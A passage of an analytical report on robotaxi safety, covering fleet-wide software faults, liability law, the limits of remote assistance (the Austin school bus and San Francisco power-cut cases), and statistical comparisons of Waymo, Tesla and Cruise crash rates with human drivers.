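Zoox's recall covered 270 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. It gave the same figures for a recall earlier that month, which followed a crash with a passenger car in Las Vegas (Zoox, 2025). A fault shared by a whole fleet can go unnoticed until particular circumstances reveal it, which took about nine months in the scooter case and two years at Cruise.

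Cruise estimated that its fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had recorded the first after a little over five million miles of driving. The chance of at least one such collision over five million miles would be about 5 percent at the lower rate and 39 percent at the higher rate. A single collision isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher estimate better.

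Even a rare fault recurs quickly in a large fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about 50 million miles a quarter in 2026. At that pace, a fault with Cruise's estimated frequency would cause a collision once every 18 days to six months. A company that waited three weeks to act might have a second collision before it did.

Safety drivers can keep a fleet's vehicles from repeating the same error. In May 2026, seven Waymos entered one work zone. If they had carried safety drivers, each driver would have had a chance to steer away, and the first could have warned the others. When a safety driver takes over, the company also learns of the error before it causes harm. Without safety drivers, the company has to find the error in its recordings, or learn of it from a remote worker, a complaint or a crash.

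Centralised control has an advantage too, because the company can stop every car at once while it prepares a correction. How much that helps depends on how soon the company recognises the problem and whether its managers are willing to interrupt the service.

### What improves without a person at the wheel

An automated driving system does not get tired, drink or look at a phone. Removing the human supervisor also removes confusion over who should act and the false reassurance of having someone present who is not watching.

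Removing the driver also prevents mistaken takeovers. In October 2018, a Waymo safety driver in Mountain View, California, took control to avoid a car moving into the lane. The driver changed lanes and hit a motorcyclist, who was injured. Waymo later claimed, based on a simulation, that its software would have avoided the collision. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the case shows that an intervention can create danger as well as remove it.

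Let e be the number of dangerous software errors per million miles, s the share that a supervisor corrects, and m the number of collisions that mistaken takeovers cause over the same distance. If every uncorrected error led to a collision, the supervisor would prevent more collisions than they caused when

se > m.

In a hypothetical case with 10 dangerous errors per million miles, a supervisor who corrects 80 percent of them prevents eight collisions, far more than the 0.5 that mistaken takeovers might add. If better software reduces the errors to 0.5 and the supervisor, now less vigilant, corrects only half of them, the supervisor prevents 0.25 collisions but still adds 0.5, so the car is safer without a supervisor.

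This is a reasonable case for removing the supervisor once the software is good enough, but it concerns only what happens before impact. A person's ability to look beneath the car or comfort someone who is hurt does not decline in the same way as the software improves. Exponent's finding about the alert driver would apply equally to a robotaxi that had driven a billion miles without a crash. Developers therefore need to replace what a person does both before and after an impact, and a low collision rate is evidence only about the first.

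### Pedestrian collisions outside the United States

Known cases from other countries do not show a simple division between cars with and without a person on board. On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle in Tokyo's Paralympic village hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judoka, as he crossed the road. Two operators were aboard, and one was moving the shuttle through a junction by joystick at walking pace or less. Toyota said that both the automatic brake and the operator's emergency brake came on, but too late to prevent contact. Kitazono's injuries kept him out of his event.

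A Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, China, on 7 July 2024 as it pulled away at a green light. Baidu said the person was crossing against the signal. Press accounts said the car had no safety driver. The pedestrian's injuries appear to have been minor.

The Tokyo shuttle was under partly manual control, so it is weak evidence about automated driving. The Wuhan collision is more relevant, but one case is little evidence of how safe a fleet is. China has no public crash-by-crash record comparable to NHTSA's, so a low number of reported collisions there may reflect underreporting.

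### Who answers for the car?

At level two, the law usually holds the driver responsible for a failure. George and colleagues describe this as difficult because automation leaves drivers less engaged and less in control. Without a driver, responsibility has to shift to a company, but how it shifts varies between traffic law, criminal law and claims for compensation.

Traffic law has had the most obvious gap, because police ordinarily issue tickets to drivers. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves and provides for licensed operators when nobody on board is in charge. The British government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027. Germany's 2021 law requires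 a human technical supervisor, who may work remotely, while the vehicle's keeper remains liable for damage. Under rules that Shenzhen adopted in 2022, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for the harm when the car is at fault, and may then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm.

An injured person may find it easier to identify whom to sue, since one company often owns the robotaxi, operates it and writes its software. Proving what went wrong can be harder because that company also holds the recordings and the code. The woman in San Francisco reportedly settled with Cruise for $8 million to $12 million, so no court decided how much of her injury came from the Nissan, the first robotaxi impact or the dragging.

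Fault may also be spread across many people. George and colleagues discuss the principle that an automated system's behaviour should be traceable to at least one responsible human. At Cruise, some people wrote the rule for side impacts, others produced the map with the wrong lane edge, and managers approved driverless operation. Each contributed to the outcome, but none was in the position of a driver who feels a bump and decides to keep driving.

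Criminal law is particularly hard to apply to such a chain of decisions. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. In San Francisco, the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for entering the road against the signal. Federal prosecutors' case against Cruise was about the false report it filed, not how its car drove.

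## How far can a remote worker stand in for a driver?

After the collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A remote worker can therefore do some of what a driver would do after a crash. Preventing a crash is much harder, because the worker usually isn't watching the car when the danger appears.

### Advice and driving

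In remote assistance, a worker sends a driverless vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 regulations, counts anyone outside the driver's seat who performs even part of the driving in real time as a remote driver.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American operators which method they use. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only give advice, which a lorry follows only when it can do so safely. Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro gave similar answers. Tesla's staff may also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), starting from a standstill, when everything else has failed.

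The distinction between advising a car and driving it is less sharp in practice. Waymo has built a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. The company told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training. Advice can also change what a car is allowed to do. At May Mobility, the software still steers, but workers can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

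### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a van that blocks most of its lane, and the software can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting to move. The car sends a request for help. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that its cars may send such requests even when they could confidently proceed. Waymo's system passes the request to an available worker certified for that type of question.

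At Zoox, the worker's screen shows the sensor data and the vehicle's planned next move. Motional's workers can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Depending on the question, the worker may answer yes or no, approve the software's plan, or draw a path around the van.

The software remains in control while it waits for the worker's answer. It may hold the car still, or drive on if the van moves and it no longer needs help. Waymo says the "vast majority" of its requests resolve themselves during the wait. If the worker suggests a path, the software checks that the path is clear before using it. In a video that Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

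Waymo said remote workers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Each worker then returns to a common pool and may next help a car in another city. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional leaves the vehicle stopped and may send staff to it.

Motional also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6 percent now. Such figures on the content of requests are rare, but these are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether its vehicles need less help overall.

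### Why help arrives too late

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres every second. The table compares how far it would travel before stopping, depending on who or what triggered the brakes. The distances are based on braking at 8 metres per second squared and a worker who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard. The connection delays are Waymo's medians, counted once for the video to reach the worker and once for the command to return.

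| Who responds | Time before braking | Distance covered in that time | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the car | 0.2 s | 3 m | 14 m |
| US worker already watching | 1.8 s | 24 m | 35 m |
| Worker in the Philippines already watching | 2.0 s | 27 m | 38 m |
| Worker who answers a request after 5 seconds | 5.0 s | 67 m | 78 m |

Comparing remote workers to drivers overstates what the workers can do, since Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously and have no brake to press. Waymo wrote that it does not design its requests to agents to help with real-time collision avoidance. In Santa Monica, the girl probably appeared less than five metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph. The car would have reached her in about 0.6 seconds, and the connection delay alone would have taken up half of that time.

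A faster connection would not remove a more basic limit. Like the fallback to a minimal risk condition, a request for help begins only when the software registers doubt, so a confidently missed pedestrian triggers none. Let d be the share of dangerous errors in which the software registers doubt early enough, and c the share of those requests that workers answer correctly and in time. Remote assistance then prevents a share

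dc

of the errors. If d is 10 percent, even perfect workers can prevent only one error in ten. Hiring more of them can raise c but does nothing for d.

Developers can raise d by making the software send requests at a lower level of doubt, but this quickly adds to the remote workers' load. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026. One extra request per mile, at 30 seconds each, would occupy about 200 remote workers at all times.

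Remote staff have more time to help after a crash than before it. Waymo wrote that an alert should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car is meant to pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over would be dangerous with someone under the car, as the Cruise collision showed. In Santa Monica, however, the car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only after a remote worker had sent directions.

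### What the operators disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the replies and follow-up answers in its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays in the table are one-way.

| Operator | Where remote staff work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
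| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The agents who deal with crashes and the police are all in the United States.

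Markey's office argues that staff abroad add a dangerous delay, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. In remote assistance, an agent takes several seconds to answer, so the extra tenth of a second each way matters little. A more serious concern is that overseas agents may not know American traffic rules, although Waymo says it trains its agents on local rules.

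All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance. Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, treats the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars is only weak evidence that the cars rarely need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If they spent half of that time giving 30-second answers, they would give about 700,000 answers a week, or nearly two for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The true number could be far lower, but 70 agents would be enough to help frequently. They are too few, however, for each car to have its own person steering it continuously.

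### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car sent a request for help with a stopped school bus and received the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a question to a remote worker in Novi: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

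The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, but the sequence strongly suggests that the worker's answer contributed. The car had stopped correctly and did not move until the worker replied. This differs from the earlier software fault, in which cars drove on to avoid blocking a bus. It is still unclear what the worker's screen showed and why the worker answered "No". The prompt may have been confusing because it asked two questions at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on.

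Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence might explain the error. A slow connection seems unlikely, because the stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed what the worker saw. The lack of a licence also seems unlikely, because the worker was in Michigan.

The software also contributed to the failure by accepting the answer. Every operator assured Markey that its vehicles reject unsafe advice. That check works well when a remote worker suggests a path with a cyclist in it, because the software can compare the advice with its own measurements. In Austin, the advice concerned a fact that the software could not determine with confidence, so its measurements could not provide the same check.

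The software could still have given its own evidence more weight. Suppose it put the chance that the signals were active at 90 percent, and workers answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance would be

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8 percent.

With the 100-to-1 weighting used earlier for an officer's stop signal, the car should keep waiting until the chance falls to about 1 percent. A second "No" from another worker would lower it to about 0.1 percent if the two workers made their mistakes independently, but they might not if both were looking at the same poor image.

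### The San Francisco power cut

A worker can answer only one car at a time, which became a problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a worker. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledged that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers contributed to congestion.

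Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals crossed, though some stops may have had other causes. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

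According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials at a later city hearing said that at least three Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

A simple calculation shows how the backlog could form. Suppose 1,000 cars send a request at about the same time and each answer takes 30 seconds. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty, as it did in February, and all of them handled only these requests, they could give 140 answers a minute. The last car would wait about seven minutes. By then, the first cars would have reached other dark traffic signals and might have sent new requests.

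A company with enough remote workers for average demand can cope when its cars need help at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed during one such outage, and he called the event an "operational management failure".

The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each request separately. For example, a worker may be helping a car at the back of the queue when the car at the front has to move first.

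More staff would not have helped cars that had lost their connection. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or fire. Most of the operators told Markey that a disconnected vehicle will pull over or stop safely by itself. This is sensible for one car, but if a whole fleet stops at once, the cars may block fire engines.

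Waymo promised to make its software handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars cross junctions with unlit traffic signals while sending fewer requests to remote workers, they will cause less congestion, but a person will check fewer of their decisions.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote worker was driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026):

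- In July 2025, a worker took over a car that would not move forward, turned left, mounted a kerb in Austin and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, again in Austin, a worker drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a worker trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

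Remote driving was involved in three of Tesla's 22 reported crashes, although the company describes it as a rare last resort. It probably accounts for a tiny share of the fleet's mileage, so its crash rate per mile is likely to be high. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports cover only crashes, and Tesla does not disclose how many interventions ended safely.

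Part of that may be due to location, since workers take over in awkward places where the software has already failed. Remote workers also have a limited view. Unlike a driver in the car, they can't get out to look for a stump in the grass or feel the tyre touch the kerb. Tesla's speed limit reduces the harm from such errors. With the 1.8-second delay from the table above, a car would travel about seven metres at 9 mph before the brakes took effect, compared with 24 metres at 30 mph.

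### Rules on remote staff

California has the most detailed American rules. Regulations it adopted in April 2026 require remote drivers and assistants to hold a valid driving licence. Remote drivers must also have held one for three years and have no negligent-driving points on it. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its Philippine centres. Companies must train their remote staff, who must be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from emergency crews.

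The rules also address some of what went wrong in the power cut. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can also close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

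A company that wants to operate without a driver must now give the DMV its response times and its average and maximum connection delays. It must also report "immobilizations", but the definition covers only vehicles that a person has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote worker and drives on does not count. Many of the long stops in December 2025 may therefore have fallen outside the rule.

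There is no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office announced in March 2026 that he would introduce a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

In Britain, licensed operators must detect and respond to problems during a journey, but the Automated Vehicles Act leaves the details to later regulations and does not specify how many workers each vehicle needs. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles allows remote staff to intervene but not to drive. In Germany, the technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or switch the system off. Germany has also allowed remote driving since December 2025, under separate rules.

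China has gone furthest in requiring remote staff. According to Human Progress, its regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule.

### Should regulators require a minimum number?

The power cut is the best argument for requiring a minimum number of remote workers. Remote workers cost money every day and citywide emergencies are rare, so a company has a reason to employ too few. Outsiders cannot check whether staffing is adequate when companies keep secret how often their vehicles request help. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators need to govern how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*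 (2025).

Under China's former ratio, Waymo would have needed about 1,000 workers on duty in February instead of 70. They could have answered 1,000 simultaneous requests in about 30 seconds. But on an ordinary day each worker would have covered only two or three trips an hour, and people with little to do tend to stop paying attention. Improving the software would not have lowered the company's staffing costs, and none of the workers could have helped a pedestrian whom the software had confidently missed.

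A limit on response times would target the problem more directly. California already has one for calls from emergency officials, and could extend it to requests from the cars. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, a company would need 250 workers to answer 1,000 requests within two minutes. The company could hire that many, train other staff to step in, or improve the software so that fewer cars need help. Regulators could test any of these by timing responses during a simulated power cut before the company adds more cars.

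## Are these failures rarer than human drivers' mistakes, and how would we know?

Waymo's cars injure pedestrians far less often per mile than human drivers do in the same cities. The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive, and no other operator has published enough data for a reliable comparison.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both. Most disputes are about the human figures, because many drivers never report their crashes and nobody records exactly where and when they drive.

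### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
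| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −84% to −97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | −63% to −92% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the differences Waymo published. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts as if the human rate were exact, so they leave out any error in that rate.

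Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in three steps. First, they divide the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways, by the miles people drove there. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, they raise the injury figures to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police.

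An injury crash is one in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, was reportedly injured. The "serious injury or death" row includes only crashes for which a police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury. If Waymo can't obtain the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. Only three cases are confirmed, so another three would reduce the difference from 95 to 90 percent.

Two papers by Waymo's researchers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* set out the method for comparing the company's crash rates with a human benchmark. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and the 2025 paper 56.7 million. For the longer distance, Waymo reports a rate of injury crashes with pedestrians 92 percent below the benchmark.

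### An independent test

IIHS, the American insurers' institute, ran its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that operators filed with NHTSA. They had 736 left after removing duplicates, incidents on private property and incidents that weren't crashes.

Many of these crashes were scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

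Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on just two crashes.

The overall figure combines human driving from all four areas, and Los Angeles accounts for 41 percent of the human miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's. Weighting each area by Waymo's mileage gives a difference of 67 percent, so the mix of areas barely affects the result.

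The study's evidence on pedestrians is much weaker. It found one police-reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four. That is 76 percent fewer, but the uncertainty interval runs from 97 percent fewer to 69 percent more. Waymo had three such crashes with cyclists, where two or three would be expected from human drivers.

### How many pedestrians would human drivers have hit?

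The two studies give very different rates of pedestrian crashes for human drivers. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, people would have had about 23 police-reported crashes with pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 93.

Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Without it, Waymo's figure would be about 63. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in location. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including Oakland and the suburbs around San Francisco, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Those districts have more pedestrians, so Waymo's approach is probably more accurate, although it depends on more assumptions.

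The conclusion holds either way. Seven crashes are 69 percent fewer than 23, with an interval of roughly 37 to 88 percent. The direction of the difference is therefore well supported, but the 93 percent figure is only as reliable as the benchmark.

Insurance claims offer another check, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared only with claims for people driving recent models, they were still 86 and 90 percent lower, so Waymo's advantage isn't just that its cars are new.

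### Roads, weather and empty cars

Some critics object that robotaxis drive in easy conditions. Comparing their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties answers much of this objection, because the human drivers drove on the same streets in mostly the same weather. These cities get little snow, however, so the result holds for them but does not extend to a winter in Toronto.

Time of day may skew the comparison against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do worse at night, or they may drive more at night, when crash rates are higher for everyone. Nobody outside the company can tell which without Waymo's mileage by hour.

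A more important gap is that both studies leave out freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover the closed lanes that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways.

Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless cars from all operators with human-driven vehicles and calculated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash injures someone.

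This matters for the "any injury" row, but not directly for pedestrians, who are equally exposed whether or not the car has a passenger. Waymo points out that airbags inflate even in an empty car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82 percent below the benchmark.

But empty driving adds miles. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of pedestrian injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be twice its rate across all miles. That would still be 85 percent below the benchmark, and the comparison would be harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also drive empty miles.

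### Can the companies' reports be trusted?

Waymo has a stake in the result, and even the independent studies depend on its mileage and crash reports. But federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Teoh and Kidd worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies, so they aren't entirely independent of Waymo, but IIHS funded their comparison.

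The written accounts are less dependable than the counts. Jang used a large language model to classify each account and compared its answers with the boxes that operators fill in on the form. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of these correctly from the operators' descriptions.

The descriptions are also incomplete. In 46 percent of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model found nothing in the description to suggest that anyone would have called the police. A study that relies on these descriptions could therefore count too few crashes.

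Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest. Because the last group is so large, these percentages add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, although they took the percentages as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. Raising the count for Waymo's driverless cars by the same proportion would shrink the difference from human drivers from 68 to about 64 percent. Even that correction could be too large, because police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car.

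### Does it matter whose fault the crash was?

Waymo's comparison counts every crash, whoever caused it. This avoids arguments over blame, and the comparison is still fair because the human benchmark also includes crashes the driver did not cause.

It is still useful to know who was at fault, because a fleet can reduce the crashes it causes much more than the crashes other people cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

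A driverless car might instead provoke crashes by braking suddenly, in which case other vehicles should run into it more often than into human-driven cars. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes are still where Waymo improves least on the human benchmark, with a reduction of only 48 percent, and they account for almost half of its injury crashes.

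*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a driver rear-ended a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian in Denver in August 2026. Police cited that driver for following too closely. Neither study would count this as a pedestrian crash, because no vehicle touched the pedestrian.

Jang's study compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it helps with operators that publish no mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller, at 19 to 56 percent of the human share. But a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still crash too often, so this comparison can't replace a crash rate.

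### What crash counts leave out

Crash counts exclude near-misses, traffic violations, most of the problems that stationary robotaxis cause, and some injuries. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites workplace records showing that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in a year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

A low crash rate can show that frequent violations aren't very dangerous, but it can't rule out danger from rare mistakes with severe consequences. If a car hit a child once in every 10,000 times it passed a stopped school bus, the 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded would produce an expected 0.0025 collisions. The crash record would almost certainly be clean, even though the cars had repeatedly broken a rule that protects children.

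We therefore need a separate rate for violations, such as the number of school buses passed illegally per 1,000 encounters, for both driverless cars and human drivers. In the January incident in Austin, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car did.

Waymo's reported crashes in California rose from 304 in 2024 to more than 590 in 2025, while its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The total rose mainly because the fleet grew. The falling rate probably overstates the improvement, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor contacts in June 2025.

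In Los Angeles County, 82 of Waymo's 186 reported crashes in 2026 happened while its car was stopped. More than 80 percent caused no apparent injury.

### What the other operators' records show

Tesla's early record looks worse than human drivers' at first sight. Its robotaxis had nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor on board. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compares this rate of one crash every 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

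That comparison has two errors. The human figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, and most crashes involve two vehicles. Waymo's page gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The correct human figure is therefore one crashed vehicle about every 300,000 miles.

The other error is that Tesla's nine crashes include incidents a driver might not have reported, such as hitting an animal. At the Austin rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers would have had between one and two police-reported crashes over the same distance. If all nine were as serious as a police-reported crash, Tesla's rate was about five times the human rate. If only 22 percent were, which is the share IIHS found across the industry under the older reporting rules, the two rates were about equal. Tesla redacts so much of its reports that outsiders can't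 determine how many were that serious.

Newer figures don't help much. The 22 crashes Tesla has reported include cars with and without a monitor, but its 3.1 million miles cover only cars without one, so dividing the crashes by the miles wouldn't give a meaningful rate. Human drivers would have at most about one injury crash with a pedestrian over that distance, so even a record with no such crashes would be little evidence that the cars are safer.

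Zoox had 18 crashes in California in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it has not published matching mileage, so we cannot calculate a comparable crash rate. We cannot calculate one for Baidu, Pony.ai or WeRide either, because China has no public crash record.

Cruise's record shows why Waymo's results can't be generalised to other level-four fleets. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars. The company had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the October 2023 collision, which gives a rate of about eight crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area was 2.4. That comparison is unfair to Cruise, whose cars worked mostly in the dense centre of the city, but Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.6.

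### Why there are too few miles to compare deaths

Human drivers kill few pedestrians per mile driven. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2025, or 2.03 per billion miles, down from 2.20 in 2024.

At that rate, average human drivers would kill about 0.55 pedestrians over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate r, the chance of driving m miles without one is

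P = e^(−rm).

Over Waymo's mileage, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 58 percent chance of a clean record.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate is below the human average, P has to fall to 5 percent. That takes

m = ln(20)/r = 3.0/2.03 = 1.48 billion miles

without a death. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than seven years to drive that far from zero. With a fleet five times as large, as it plans for the end of 2027, it would need about a year and a half.

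A single death raises the requirement to 2.3 billion miles, and a second raises it to 3.1 billion, so it matters which deaths are counted. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after an SUV hit him and he fell into the next lane, where he and a Waymo car collided. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to Waymo, its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph, and he struck its left rear.

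The Waymo car may have contributed nothing to his death. But if researchers exclude deaths after looking at the details, they need to do the same for human drivers, and they rarely have the information to do so. It is safer to decide in advance to count every death in a crash where the vehicle made contact, as Waymo does for injuries. This slightly disadvantages the fleet in the comparison, because the national figure counts each death only once, however many vehicles were involved.

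The national rate is also a crude benchmark because it includes long stretches of freeway and country road with hardly any pedestrians. The human rate per mile is probably higher on city streets, which would reduce the distance needed.

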